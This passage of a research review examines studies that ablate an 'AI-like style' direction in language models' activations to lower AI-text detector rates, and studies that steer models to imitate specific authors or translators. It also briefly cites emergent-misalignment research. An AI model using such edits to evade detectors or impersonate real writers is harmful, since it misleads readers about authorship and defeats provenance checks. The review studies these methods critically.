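Anand and colleagues computed the direction from 25 openings, five of each kind, which both models continued. At each layer, they averaged each model's states over all the tokens it wrote, then subtracted the base model's average from the post-trained model's. In four models, directions from 100 openings had cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.96 with those from 25, so 25 openings were probably enough.

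This contrast is less controlled than the one recommended earlier, which runs a single model over both sets of texts without the chat format. The direction may therefore include differences unrelated to style.

The researchers then tested every layer's direction by removing it from the whole post-trained model, not only from the layer where they had computed it. They had the edited model continue the 25 openings, scored the results with Pangram and kept the direction with the lowest detection rate. For the final test they ablated this one direction at the input of every layer and at the output of every attention and feed-forward block, with 500 new openings. The table gives the results for all eleven models:

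| Model | Pangram, unedited | Pangram, edited | Change in Binoculars (points) | Change in ImBD (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 100.0% | 2.0% | −20.8 | −45.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 98.2% | 2.6% | −58.8 | −47.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 98.8% | 4.0% | −32.6 | −35.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 99.0% | 9.3% | −10.8 | −87.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98.6% | 11.4% | −26.0 | −14.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 97.4% | 22.5% | −47.0 | −40.2 |
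| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.8% | 26.6% | −26.4 | −24.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 99.0% | 62.6% | −42.9 | −7.0 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 99.2% | 89.4% | −3.8 | −29.4 |
| Tulu-3-8B | 99.0% | 93.0% | +8.5 | −0.4 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 95.6% | 89.8% | +12.2 | −2.4 |

Pangram's rate fell by 73 to 98 points in seven models (eight in the paper's text), but by only about 6 points in Tulu-3 and OLMo-3. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, since the rate hardly changed for the smallest Qwen model but fell by 90 points for the next smallest.

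The detectors Binoculars and ImBD were not used to choose the direction. ImBD's detection rate fell in every model, and Binoculars' fell in nine of the eleven, although the paper's text gives the number as ten. This is good evidence that the edit does more than exploit a quirk of Pangram. A fourth detector, RAIDAR, also gave lower scores throughout, but its accuracy was only 54% in the researchers' own comparison, so its results add little evidence.

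The results behind the averages differ widely between kinds of text. In a smaller test on Llama-3.1-8B, with 25 texts of each kind, Pangram still flagged 60% of the edited opinion pieces and 56% of the stories, but only 8% of the news articles and 4% of the abstracts. The figure for abstracts is less reliable, because Pangram separated human from post-trained abstracts with only 60% accuracy.

Directions computed from one kind of text, such as stories, did not reliably work better on that kind of text than the general direction. Across ten combinations of model and kind of text, the general direction gave a lower detection rate, averaged over Pangram and GPTZero, in six, the specialised one did in three, and they tied in one. The specialised directions had cosines of roughly 0.4 to 0.87 with each other, so different kinds of text evidently share part of the shift. The rest may be too specific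 to help, or too noisy in a sample of 25.

### The controls

For four models, the researchers also ablated five random directions, perpendicular to one another and to the chosen direction. The best of the five lowered Pangram's rate by at most 1.6 points, while the chosen direction lowered it by 69.8 to 99.2. Across six detectors, the chosen direction had the larger effect in 22 of 24 comparisons.

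This shows that ablating just any direction doesn't have the same effect, but it has the weakness described earlier: a state has almost no component along a random direction, so there is little to remove. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, removing a random direction at least changed the wording of most responses, a check that Anand and colleagues don't report. They also ran the control only on four models where the edit works, so it provides no evidence about the failures.

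A stricter control would compute a direction at every layer from a contrast unrelated to post-training, such as news against fiction, and use Pangram's scores to select the best one. This search would have the same chance of finding a damaging direction as the original search, and the resulting edit would remove a component of realistic size.

The researchers' pseudocode applies the edit to the whole residual stream at the input of every layer, which helps explain why a strength of only 0.25 had such a large effect on detectors. Partial removal compounds across layers, as described earlier. If each of 32 layers adds the same amount along the direction, a strength of 0.25 leaves only about 9% of the total. Text quality was worst at 2, the highest strength they tried. At that strength, each edit reverses the sign of the accumulated component without shrinking it, so the later layers receive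 states that alternate between too much and too little of it.

### What happens to the prose

Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated fluency and relevance from 1 to 5 for continuations of 50 openings, comparing the unedited, edited and base models in pairs. One of the paper's authors then rated 60 pairs of responses without seeing which system had written them. The gaps in average score were:

| Comparison | Fluency, LLM judge | Relevance, LLM judge | Fluency, human | Relevance, human |
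|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited minus edited | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Unedited minus base | 1.69 | 2.82 | 0.86 | 1.00 |

The edited models stayed on the subject much better than the base models did, so the edit doesn't simply undo post-training. The loss of fluency is more serious, because three quarters of a point is a large drop on a five-point scale. It is almost half of the gap between the post-trained models and the base models, which the judge rated much less fluent.

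The average may also understate how much the edit harms fluency. The 50 openings came from five models, including OLMo-3, where the edit hardly affects Pangram's verdict, and a version of Tulu-3. The effect is just as small in the final version of Tulu-3 but larger in earlier ones, and either kind may have been used. If the five models had equal shares and OLMo-3 lost no fluency, the other four would have lost an average of 0.95 points. If Tulu-3 lost none either, the remaining three would have lost an average of 1.27. The edit could damage OLMo-3's prose without making it any less AI-like, so separate scores for each model would be more useful than the average.

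The human ratings agree, but they come from one rater and 20 pairs per comparison, so they are a sanity check rather than a second measurement. The rater was also an author who knew what the edit does and might have recognised its results without a label.

In one sample passage, Qwen2.5-7B continues a story about a family of clouds. The unedited version has a wind that whispers secrets through an ancient oak and a mother who is "a majestic cumulonimbus". In the edited version, the narrator walks through heavy rain between a brother and a sister, can't remember ever having been so wet and finds it hard to see. The judge gave this version full marks, and it is plainer. But the narrator no longer seems to be a cloud, so the edit may have removed the story's premise along with the ornament. The edited version also uses "so hard" three times in a few lines.

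The edit did less damage to a student essay on labour unions. The edited version kept the argument and corrected an awkward opening phrase in the unedited one.

The worst example is an essay by Llama-3.1-8B on traditional Chinese values. The edit lowered its fluency score from 5 to 2. The unedited version says that "this dissertation aims to explore" the evolution of these values. The edited version begins with a sensible list of values, such as respect and hard work, but soon becomes ungrammatical. It says that people still learn from their parents and also need to change, because they "can't be the same like them".

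These passages suggest that some of the drop in Pangram's rate could come from damage to the text. Assistants rarely make mistakes, so a clumsy or ungrammatical text may look less like an assistant's to a detector. Comparing only texts with full marks for fluency would show how much of the drop remains. Even the good passages are simpler and flatter than the assistant's prose, and they don't read like the work of a skilled human author.

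### The choice of detector

After the edit, the detectors disagree sharply. These are the shares of 125 texts that each one still classed as AI-written:

| Detector | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 29.6% | 1.6% | 13.6% |
| GPTZero | 34.5% | 10.3% | 7.9% |
| ImBD | 81.1% | 60.0% | 85.6% |
| Originality | 83.5% | 73.3% | 88.0% |
| Binoculars | 75.0% | 72.0% | 71.2% |
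| Fast-DetectGPT | 91.4% | 96.2% | 92.9% |

The edit removed most of the AI-like style according to the first two rows, but most of it remains according to the other four. Some of the disagreement comes from inaccurate detectors, since Fast-DetectGPT and Originality also flag a fair amount of human text. But ImBD and Originality were both about 90% accurate on unedited text, close to GPTZero's 91%, so ignoring them would be arbitrary.

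The researchers also used other detectors to select the direction. In Llama, the results were identical whether they used Fast-DetectGPT, Binoculars or ImBD, so all three evidently led to the same direction. Removing it lowered Binoculars' rate to zero and Fast-DetectGPT's to 22%, but left Pangram's at 79%. Removing the direction selected with Pangram had lowered Pangram's rate to 30% and left Binoculars' at 75%.

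So at least two directions in Llama affect how AI-like its text appears, and each affects mainly one group of detectors. The directions may correspond to different parts of the style. Pangram might respond more to phrasing and structure, for instance, while Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT measure how predictable the words are to a language model. Alternatively, the second direction may mostly damage the text, since nonsense is also unpredictable. Fluency ratings for those outputs would help decide between these explanations.

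Counting grammatical features would be a better test of the style. If the direction carries the style that post-training adds, removing it should bring participial clauses and nominalizations back towards the base model's rates, and the word "palpable" should become rarer. The counts would also show which features remain after the edit, which a detector's single score can't do.

### Why some models hardly change

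Tulu-3 is a useful case because its developers started from Llama-3.1-8B, the same base model as Meta's own Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and published the model after each stage of post-training: supervised fine-tuning, DPO (training on preferred and rejected answers) and finally reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. OLMo-3 has similar stages. Averaged over the five kinds of text, removing the direction lowered Pangram's rate by these amounts:

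| Model | After fine-tuning | After DPO | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3-8B | 42.9 points | 3.2 points | 6.1 points |
| OLMo-3-7B | −5.2 points | 5.4 points | 5.8 points |

In Tulu-3, the removable part of the style is strongest after supervised fine-tuning, but OLMo-3 shows the opposite. Removing the direction after OLMo-3's fine-tuning stage made Pangram flag more texts in four of the five kinds, including 23 points more for news. Anand and colleagues conclude that the Tulu-3 pattern holds generally, but two families with opposite results don't yet establish a general rule.

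Even for Tulu-3, the figures measure how much of the AI-like style one direction can remove, so they don't establish that fine-tuning creates most of it. The direction removes very little from the final Tulu-3 model, which is still flagged 99% of the time. DPO may have spread the style over more directions, or strengthened it so much that removing one part no longer changes the detector's verdict. In either case, a detector that gives nearly every text a yes or no would miss a partial reduction.

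Tulu-3's direction looks similar to that of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The researchers used each model's unembedding matrix to find the words its direction makes more likely, then compared the words' meanings with a separate embedding model. On this measure, the directions of Llama and the three Tulu-3 models had similarities of 0.91 to 0.98. Yet removing the direction lowered Pangram's rate by 73 points in Llama and by 6 in the final Tulu-3.

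Two directions can favour words with similar meanings without being the same vector, and even the same vector could have different effects in two models with different weights. Removing Llama's direction from Tulu-3 is a reasonable test because the models share a base model. If this worked, the method had probably picked the wrong vector for Tulu-3, and if it failed, Tulu-3 must be able to produce the style without Llama's direction.

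### What "single direction" can mean here

The experiments are good evidence that, in Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and all but the smallest Qwen model, one direction has a large causal effect on the features that Pangram and GPTZero detect. Anand and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments don't support the stronger claim that AI-like style is a single direction. They add that the direction isn't purely stylistic, since removing more of it also harms fluency and relevance.

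The direction may not be the difference between the two models. That difference changes from layer to layer, so removing each layer's own version of it should work at least as well as removing the single direction. This barely worked in Llama and Qwen2.5-7B, where Pangram's rate was still 85.5% and 92.8%. It matched the single direction only in Gemma, at 0.8% compared with 1.6%. The single direction's success in the other two models therefore depends on something about that particular vector that nobody has yet explained.

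The edit may also remove more than post-training added, because it sets the component to zero and the base model's average may not be zero. This could be one reason for the broken grammar in the essay on Chinese values. Setting the component to the base model's average instead would better test the claim that the added part carries the style.

This distinction can matter a lot, as research on a different behaviour shows. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes earlier experiments on a model that gave harmful answers to 17% of questions after fine-tuning on narrow data. Removing one direction from the residual stream at every layer reduced this to 0.25%. Removing it only from the changes that fine-tuning had made reduced the rate to 13%. Most of the first edit's effect must therefore have come from removing the direction from parts of the stream that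 fine-tuning hadn't directly changed.

The same paper reports that Lu and colleagues, who identified the Assistant Axis, also found a direction in base models that separates assistants from other characters. Post-training may therefore have taken a style the base model could already produce and made it the default, instead of creating a new one. Anand and colleagues tested only removal, so their results fit either account. Adding their direction to a base model could help distinguish the two. If the model began to hedge, write tidy paragraphs and mention tapestries, the style must have been available before post-training.

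## Imitating a particular writer

Formality affects almost every sentence of a formal letter, and a researcher can collect thousands of formal texts. A person's own style is mostly a mix of weaker habits that other people share, such as often using brackets or ending on a question. A researcher can fine-tune a model on a novelist's complete works, but for most writers only some emails or posts are available.

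As a rough calculation, suppose the samples contain 80 sentences in total, and the author uses a certain construction in 10% of sentences, while other people use it in 8%. The expected counts are 8 and 6.4, but chance moves the author's count by about 2.7 in either direction. In about 30% of cases, the construction would be rarer in the samples than in other people's writing. Someone who already knew twenty independent habits of this size could use them to tell the author from an average writer about nine times in ten. An imitator who had to learn them from the samples would get about six of the twenty backwards.

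Topic can be mistaken for style. A text about sailing may look like the work of a blogger who often sails, even if its sentences are nothing like his.

### Prompting with samples

The simplest way to imitate a writer is to show a chat model a few of their texts and ask it for another. Editing the residual stream is worthwhile only if it produces a closer imitation.

Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me If You Can?*, tested this kind of prompting on 400 authors of news articles, emails, Reddit posts and blogs. GPT-4.1 summarised texts by each author, and six models wrote new texts from the summaries and five randomly chosen samples of the author's writing. Four of the models also wrote from the summaries alone. The researchers had trained two kinds of classifier on the authors' other texts. One ranks the likely authors of a text, and the other, a verifier, judges whether two texts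 have the same author. These are the results for Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the better imitators:

| | News | Emails | Reddit | Blogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author in the top five: chance | 10% | 3% | 5% | 5% |
| Author in the top five: summary only | 88% | 29% | 19% | 20% |
| Author in the top five: summary and five samples | 92% | 60% | 36% | 44% |
| Author in the top five: author's own texts | 95% | 80% | 90% | 96% |
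| Verifier accepts: summary only | 94% | 86% | 53% | 10% |
| Verifier accepts: summary and five samples | 97% | 96% | 66% | 21% |

The verifier accepted 94% of the news articles that the model wrote from only a summary, with no information about the author's style. It compared each one with the article that the summary was based on, so its scores probably reflected mostly the shared content. Its high scores for news and emails are therefore weak evidence of imitation.

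Adding writing samples closed about 60% of the gap between summary-only texts and the author's own for emails, but only 23% on Reddit and 33% on blogs. Some of that improvement may not be in style, because five emails can also show the sender's name, colleagues and usual sign-off.

A third measure gave very different results. The researchers built a profile of each author from counts of grammatical and psychological features. They then checked how often a text was closer to its own author's profile than to the others. In a smaller test with three models, generated blog posts passed this check 82.7% of the time, slightly more often than the bloggers' real posts (81.9%), but the verifier accepted only 19% of the same generated posts. Imitation of blogs was therefore either the most or the least successful, depending on the measure.

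Showing the models ten samples instead of two made little difference. Choosing samples on the same topic as the new text made the results worse. The share of emails with the true author in the top five fell from 69% to 36%. Wang and colleagues suggest that samples on one topic show too little of the author's range.

In *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (2026), GPT-4o rewrote one outsider's text per collection to imitate the language of each target author. The content stayed the same, so differences in the verifier's scores had to come from the imitation. The negative result in the title doesn't necessarily contradict the 94 to 97% acceptance rates for news, because the verifier in that earlier test could rely on content.

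The models in *Catch Me If You Can?* date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may be better imitators. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) studies models available in January 2026 and describes the findings of earlier research as mixed. Simple prompts with little text from the author tend to fail, but some models do better than others and some authors are easier to imitate, for reasons nobody had yet explained.

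### One vector per author

Zhang and colleagues' method, StyleVector, contrasts an author's texts with GPT-3.5-turbo's answers to the same inputs. They tested it in Llama-2-7B-chat on six tasks from two personalised writing benchmarks, LaMP (short texts) and LongLaMP (longer texts). The number of past texts per author ranged from about 18 for tweets to 287 for headlines.

The table below compares StyleVector with two alternatives. Retrieval finds two of the author's past texts that suit the new input and puts them in the prompt. Fine-tuning trains a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, for each author. The scores are ROUGE-L, which measures the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both the output and the text the author wrote. For retrieval and fine-tuning, the table shows the better of two versions.

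| Task | Unedited model | Retrieval | Fine-tuning | StyleVector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts | 0.206 | 0.204 | 0.204 | 0.206 |
| Reddit posts | 0.130 | 0.126 | 0.130 | 0.136 |
| Product reviews | 0.138 | 0.139 | 0.136 | 0.145 |
| News headlines | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.041 | 0.041 |
| Titles of scholarly papers | 0.109 | 0.092 | 0.110 | 0.137 |
| Tweets | 0.251 | 0.257 | 0.234 | 0.283 |

StyleVector scored highest on every task. It beat the best alternative for each task by an average of 7.5%, but most of that gain comes from scholarly titles (24%) and tweets (10%). On the other four tasks, the gain averages under 3%. The paper's task-by-task improvements are a little larger because they compare StyleVector with the unedited model.

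ROUGE-L is also a poor measure of style. The child-safety writer's own headline was "Social Media Gone Awry: Tips for Teens to Stay Safe", and StyleVector produced "Keeping Your Teen Safe Online: Tips and Strategies for Parents". Each headline has ten words, and the longest series of words they share in the same order is "tips" and "for", which gives a score of 0.2. The colon is the clearest sign of the writer's style in StyleVector's headline, but the usual versions of ROUGE ignore punctuation.

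The unedited model responded to the same request with "Set boundaries and rules for internet use", which is advice rather than a headline. An edit that only made the output look like a headline could raise the score without imitating anyone. Comparing each author's vector with another author's on the same task would separate the effect of headline form from that of imitation. Zhang and colleagues instead compared positive and negative strengths and found that negative ones lowered the score, which either effect would explain.

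They do have some evidence that the vector carries particular habits, though it comes from one author and two conspicuous habits. When they had GPT rewrite the author's past headlines in an exclamatory tone and recomputed the vector, the new headline ended in an exclamation mark. When they removed the colons from the past headlines, the colon disappeared from the output too. They also found groups of authors with similar vectors, including one whose members began headlines with a number and ended them with a word such as "PHOTOS" in brackets. That habit could come from the publication rather than the writer.

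Retrieval may also have been a weak baseline, because it used only two samples and chose them by their similarity to the new input. That kind of selection made imitation worse in *Catch Me If You Can?*. The results don't show whether StyleVector would outperform a baseline that used five or twenty varied samples.

The saving in storage is clearer. A vector takes up 0.01 MB per author, while an adapter takes up 17 MB, about 1,700 times as much. Storing the author's texts for retrieval also takes little space, at 0.1 to 0.83 MB. Preparing a vector took 12 to 27 seconds per author, compared with 62 to 132 seconds for training an adapter and about a second for retrieval.

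### Rewriting a sample aspect by aspect

*Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?* introduces A3S (Aspect-Aware Activation Steering). A3S finds a direction for each aspect of an author's style by using rewrites of the author's text that reverse only that aspect. An earlier section described the component these directions share and how the remainders conflict. The main version merges the directions for figurative language, tone, perspective and structure. With four rewrites per aspect, a new author requires 16 rewrites, which took about half a minute.

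The method then searches for a separate strength for each input. It starts from a strength that worked before and raises it in steps of 0.05 until the output starts repeating itself, fails to end properly or departs too far from the unedited model's predictions. If the starting strength already fails, the search goes down instead. A finer search nearby maximises

$$J(\alpha) = \frac{\alpha\,\lvert y_\alpha\rvert}{1+P}$$

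where $\lvert y_\alpha\rvert$ is the length of the output and $P$ is a penalty for unnatural predictions. Nothing in this formula measures the author's style or the meaning of the text. The search assumes that the strongest edit the model can withstand is the best one, and at equal strength and penalty it prefers the longer output.

On Llama-3.2-3B, the search scored 0.480 for closeness to the author's style in one embedding and 0.694 for similarity in meaning to the source. A fixed strength of 0.5 scored 0.409 and 0.761, so the search came closer to the author's style but preserved less of the source's meaning. On Qwen3-4B, the search improved both scores.

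The task in the main tests was to rewrite a text by one person in the style of another. The tests used 3,600 pairs of source texts and target authors from Reddit, 1,496 tweets from LaMP and 100 long posts from LongLaMP. The seven baselines were:

- simple prompting, which shows the model the target author's sample and asks for an imitation;
- STYLL, RG and aspect prompting, which have the model describe the author's style before it rewrites the text;
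- the vectors of Konen and colleagues;
- global steering, a single direction in the manner of StyleVector;
- TinyStyler, a small model trained to rewrite text from a style embedding.

The next table gives the results on Reddit. Every method uses Qwen3-4B except TinyStyler, which uses its own model. LUAR and StyleCAV are style embeddings, and their scores measure how close the output is to the target author's sample, from 0 to 1. "Overlap" is ROUGE-L with that sample, and a high score suggests copying. "Length" is relative to the source text.

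| Method | LUAR | StyleCAV | Meaning | Overlap | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple prompting | 0.770 | 0.737 | 0.607 | 0.411 | 14.3 |
| STYLL | 0.651 | 0.527 | 0.699 | 0.084 | 13.0 |
| RG | 0.653 | 0.533 | 0.796 | 0.074 | 25.6 |
| Aspect prompting | 0.653 | 0.478 | 0.662 | 0.113 | 17.3 |
| Konen and colleagues | 0.651 | 0.512 | 0.729 | 0.057 | 2.2 |
| Global steering | 0.660 | 0.655 | 0.770 | 0.045 | 1.6 |
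| TinyStyler | 0.648 | 0.788 | 0.735 | 0.068 | 4.4 |
| A3S | 0.665 | 0.678 | 0.821 | 0.044 | 1.3 |

Simple prompting had the best LUAR score because it copied the sample. A perfect copy would score 1 for style in any embedding, since the comparison is with the sample itself, but it would contain nothing from the source. Llama came close to this. Its outputs were 23 times as long as the source texts, their overlap with the sample was 0.591 and their similarity in meaning to the source was only 0.293. Any test that scores imitations against a sample the model has seen needs a check for copied wording. Comparing the imitations with other texts by the same author would be better still.

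Among the remaining methods, A3S with Qwen has the highest LUAR score on all three benchmarks, but the margins are tiny. On tweets it scores 0.742, against 0.741 for aspect prompting and 0.740 for global steering. It's also hard to say how far a score of 0.665 is from successful imitation, because there is no score for a genuine text by the target author.

The benefit of separating the aspects depends a lot on the model. On Reddit, A3S beat global steering by 0.124 on StyleCAV with Llama, but by only 0.023 with Qwen. On tweets, the margins were 0.196 and 0.019. A single direction seems to work nearly as well in Qwen, the stronger model.

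TinyStyler scored higher than A3S on StyleCAV for Reddit and tweets, but the comparison is unfair because TinyStyler is conditioned on the same embedding that is used to compute the score. Its outputs were also 4.4 times as long as the source texts on Reddit and 2.3 times as long for tweets, and a longer text gives an embedding more evidence of style. On the long posts, where its outputs were only a third as long as the sources, TinyStyler scored 0.714 and A3S scored 0.715.

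Tran and colleagues therefore asked people to compare A3S with TinyStyler directly. Three annotators judged each of 70 Reddit items, choosing A3S in 114 cases and TinyStyler in 71, with no preference in 25. Excluding those 25, A3S won 61.6% of the comparisons, with a 95% confidence interval of 53.3 to 69.7%. The items were the 70 shortest, chosen to save the annotators reading time. Annotators could also answer that neither text matched the author, but the published counts have only three categories, so they don't show how often both imitations failed.

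GPT-4.1, judging the full test sets, preferred A3S in 66.7% of cases for Reddit, 79.5% for tweets and 92% for long posts. Length could explain part of this too, since a judge may well reject a long post that TinyStyler has cut to a third of its length, whatever its style. Neither the human judges nor GPT-4.1 compared A3S with prompting or global steering, so the preference results don't show whether readers would notice the benefit of using several aspects.

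The sample outputs on Reddit are another reason for caution. One writer's sample includes a few words in capitals, and A3S turned a sentence about the footballer Verratti into "VerrATTI IS PRACtically UNTACHOOL!!!!!". The capitals exaggerate the target style, but "UNTACHOOL" is a corrupted word. Another output adds "lol" twice and drops the source's point about what a football manager wants. Breaking a text's spelling can move its embedding closer to those of careless writers, and searching for the highest workable strength makes such damage more likely.

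### Two translators of the same book

Two translations of the same novel have the same content, so a classifier can't tell the translators apart by topic. Scalena, Sarti and colleagues (2026) used this to test imitation in *Steering Large Language Models for Machine Translation Personalization*. They took seven novels in different languages, each with two published English translations, and for each novel trained a classifier to tell the two translators and a machine translation apart. The classifiers were right 86% of the time on average, from 77% for the Japanese novel to 99% for the Chinese one.

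They then had three chat models translate new paragraphs in the style of one translator, using 20 paragraphs of that translator's work as examples. They tried three methods. For prompting, they included all 20 examples in the prompt. For activation addition, they used the difference between the model's mean activations on the translator's versions and on its own. For ReFT, they trained an edit to the model's activations on the same examples.

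Their own method edits features from a sparse autoencoder. It selects the 40 features whose activity best distinguishes the human translator's work from the machine's. While the model writes, the method sets these features to values typical of the translator, multiplied by a strength factor. Twenty examples are few for choosing among thousands of features, since some features will separate the two groups by chance. Consistent with this, the method improved steadily with more examples in a separate test on *Crime and Punishment*.

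Each cell of the table gives the average probability that the classifier assigned to the target translator and the average probability that it assigned to either human translator.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 0.10 / 0.21 | 0.08 / 0.15 | 0.08 / 0.24 |
| GPT-4o's description of the style | 0.22 / 0.30 | 0.22 / 0.41 | 0.23 / 0.56 |
| Prompt with 20 examples | 0.24 / 0.37 | 0.31 / 0.48 | 0.32 / 0.58 |
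| Activation addition | 0.22 / 0.27 | 0.24 / 0.32 | 0.36 / 0.55 |
| ReFT | 0.22 / 0.31 | 0.34 / 0.46 | 0.38 / 0.53 |
| Autoencoder features | 0.27 / 0.39 | 0.33 / 0.46 | 0.31 / 0.59 |

Editing did about as well as prompting with 20 examples. The conclusion that the autoencoder method outperforms both prompting and other edits is clearly supported only for the smallest model. The method's practical advantage is speed, because the model doesn't have to process the examples for every paragraph. Gemma 2 9B wrote 25 tokens per second with the edit and 17 with the long prompt. Scores on an automatic measure of translation quality hardly differed between methods.

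Comparing the two numbers in each cell also helps to separate a human style from a particular person's style. Each translator was the target in turn, so an edit that made the text more human without favouring either translator would give the target half of the human probability on average. (Llama's figures without examples, 0.08 and 0.24, don't fit this, so one of them may be wrong.) In Llama, the autoencoder edit gave the target 0.31 out of 0.59, barely more than half, so most of its effect was to make the text less like machine translation. Activation addition gave the target 65% of the human probability in Llama and 75 to 81% in the Gemma models, so its effects were smaller but more specific to the translator.

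The classifier's scores are weak evidence of how good the imitation is. At very high strengths, it assigned nearly all the probability to human translators for some languages, although the text was mostly nonsense. At normal strengths, it may rely on narrow clues, such as how a translator spells a character's name. Even so, the target translator's probability was 0.38 at best, so on average the classifier still put most of the probability on the machine or the other translator.

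### Turning a style embedding into instructions

Descriptions of a style did worse than examples in the translation study. This may be because language models are bad at working out which instructions produced a text, as Kim and Jurgens (2026) found in *Interpreting Style Representations via Style-Eliciting Prompts*. When they asked a model to describe the style of texts that other models had written by following instructions, its descriptions matched the real instructions less well than instructions drawn at random from their dataset did.

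They trained a system to do this from style embeddings instead. GPT-4o proposed short instructions such as "Use short, punchy words", and the researchers removed near-duplicates, leaving 1,010. Three models then answered real questions from websites under random combinations of one to ten instructions, producing 1.8 million answers. A separate model converted each answer into a style embedding. A small network learned to turn the embedding into 20 artificial token vectors, and an unmodified language model, Ministral-8B, wrote out the original instructions from those vectors.

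The result is an ordinary prompt, so it also works with closed models, whose internal states outsiders can't edit. The writing model never receives the author's text, so it can't copy the author's words. However, the instructions come from a set of common features, so they are unlikely to capture a habit that only one person has.

For the test on human writing, Kim and Jurgens took answers that people had written on the same websites, about 80 words long on average. They turned the embedding of each into a prompt, had Ministral-8B answer a different question with it, and measured the distance between the two texts in three embeddings. The baselines included four prompts that showed the model the human text and asked for an imitation. Smaller distances are better:

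| Method | The system's own embedding | LUAR | StyleDistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions from the embedding | 27.7 | 6.3 | 7.5 |
| Best prompt that shows the text | 35.5 | 9.3 | 8.9 |
| TinyStyler | 54.7 | 11.8 | 14.4 |

The instructions beat the best prompt by 22% in the system's own embedding, 32% in LUAR and 16% in StyleDistance. The 26.1% in the paper's introduction is the gain over a prompt that the researchers wrote, which wasn't the best prompt. The two outside embeddings matter most, because the system's own embedding supplied the information for the instructions. The distance for human texts was also close to the system's 26.1 for artificial texts, so the system worked well on writing unlike its training data.

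It is less clear how good an imitation a distance of 27.7 represents. The distance between two genuine texts by the same person would be a reference point, but the test uses single answers. It therefore measures how well a model imitates one short text, which is easier than capturing what a person's texts have in common.

### Closeness, preference and recognition

Success at imitation can mean that the output is close to the author's texts by some automatic measure, that readers prefer it to another imitation, or that they recognise it as the author's. The studies cover these unevenly:

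| Study | Closeness | Readers' preference | Recognition as the author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch Me If You Can? | Counts of features | Not tested | Classifiers, among 50 to 150 authors |
| StyleVector | Shared wording | Not tested | Not tested |
| A3S | Three style embeddings | 70 short Reddit items, against TinyStyler only | Not tested |
| Translators | Not tested separately | Not tested | Classifier, between two translators and a machine |
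| Instructions from embeddings | Three style embeddings | Not tested | Not tested |

Most of the evidence is about closeness, which is a poor guide to recognition. *PersonalBench* (2026) shows how much the two can differ. Its researchers used four methods to generate 1,000 texts for 50 authors, compared them in LUAR and reported an AUC, which here is the chance that a pair of texts for the same author is more similar than a pair for different authors (0.5 is random). The AUC was 0.918 between generated texts, so the models gave each author a distinct and consistent voice. It was only 0.632 between generated texts and the authors' real ones, so that voice was mostly not the author's own.

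A study that checked only whether outputs differed between authors would have counted this as a success. The choice of measure also matters, because a method that wins on one may be no better on others. In *PersonalBench*, scores from LUAR, from an LLM judge and from counts of stylistic features were almost uncorrelated, with correlations below 0.07 in absolute value. *PersonalBench* also shows that carelessly extracting the content to write about can carry over the author's voice, which raised the share of unpersonalised texts that passed as the author's by 28 percentage points. The same problem could affect any test that starts from a summary of the author's own text.

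None of these studies asked people whether they recognised the author. A suitable test would be to edit the model once with writer A's vector and once with writer B's, have it write each time about the same subject, which neither writer has covered, and cut both outputs to the same length. Readers would then match each output to a writer. They would be right about half the time if they guessed, or if the vectors only made the text less like a chatbot's. The readers should already know both writers well, because strangers given a few samples would have as little evidence as the model did.

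## Whether edited text passes for human writing

A text can read as human without resembling any particular author. When people call machine prose "human-like", they may mean any of four things:

- it lacks the habits of chat assistants, such as stock phrases and tidy conclusions;
- an AI-text detector doesn't flag it;
- readers believe that a person wrote it;
- a collection of such texts varies as much as a collection by many different people.

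Variety can only be judged across a set of texts. An edited model might write an essay that every teacher believes a student wrote, but then write nearly the same essay for everyone in the class.

A text can meet one of these standards and fail another. In *IdeaLens* (2026), people wrote 50 stories in their own words, each from an outline of a model's story. Three detectors that analyze prose flagged between 0 and 8% of them as machine-written. A detector that analyzes ideas flagged 68% when given outlines of the finished stories, but only 6% when given the full texts.

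Detectors rarely flag text from base models, although it is much less fluent than an assistant's. Anand and colleagues therefore say that their measures, overlap with existing prose and detection rates, don't fully capture human-likeness.

No published study appears to have tested text produced by editing style directions against all four standards. The best evidence comes from studies that changed a model's prose in other ways, by fine-tuning or by hand.

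### Fine-tuned models against trained writers

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared models with 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes. The writers and the models wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. Both received 20 excerpts from the author being imitated, a description of that author's style and a detailed account of what happens in one of the author's real passages.

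GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro first worked from this prompt alone. The researchers then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors, leaving out the passages that the writers had to imitate. The 28 writers and 516 college-educated readers compared pairs of passages without knowing which came from a model. They chose the better-written passage in some comparisons and, in others, the one closer in style to the author's real passage. The table shows how often they chose the model's passage:

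| Readers | Prompted: style | Prompted: quality | Fine-tuned: style | Fine-tuned: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | 29% | 27% | 74% | 58% |
| College-educated readers | 51% | 57% | 80% | 70% |

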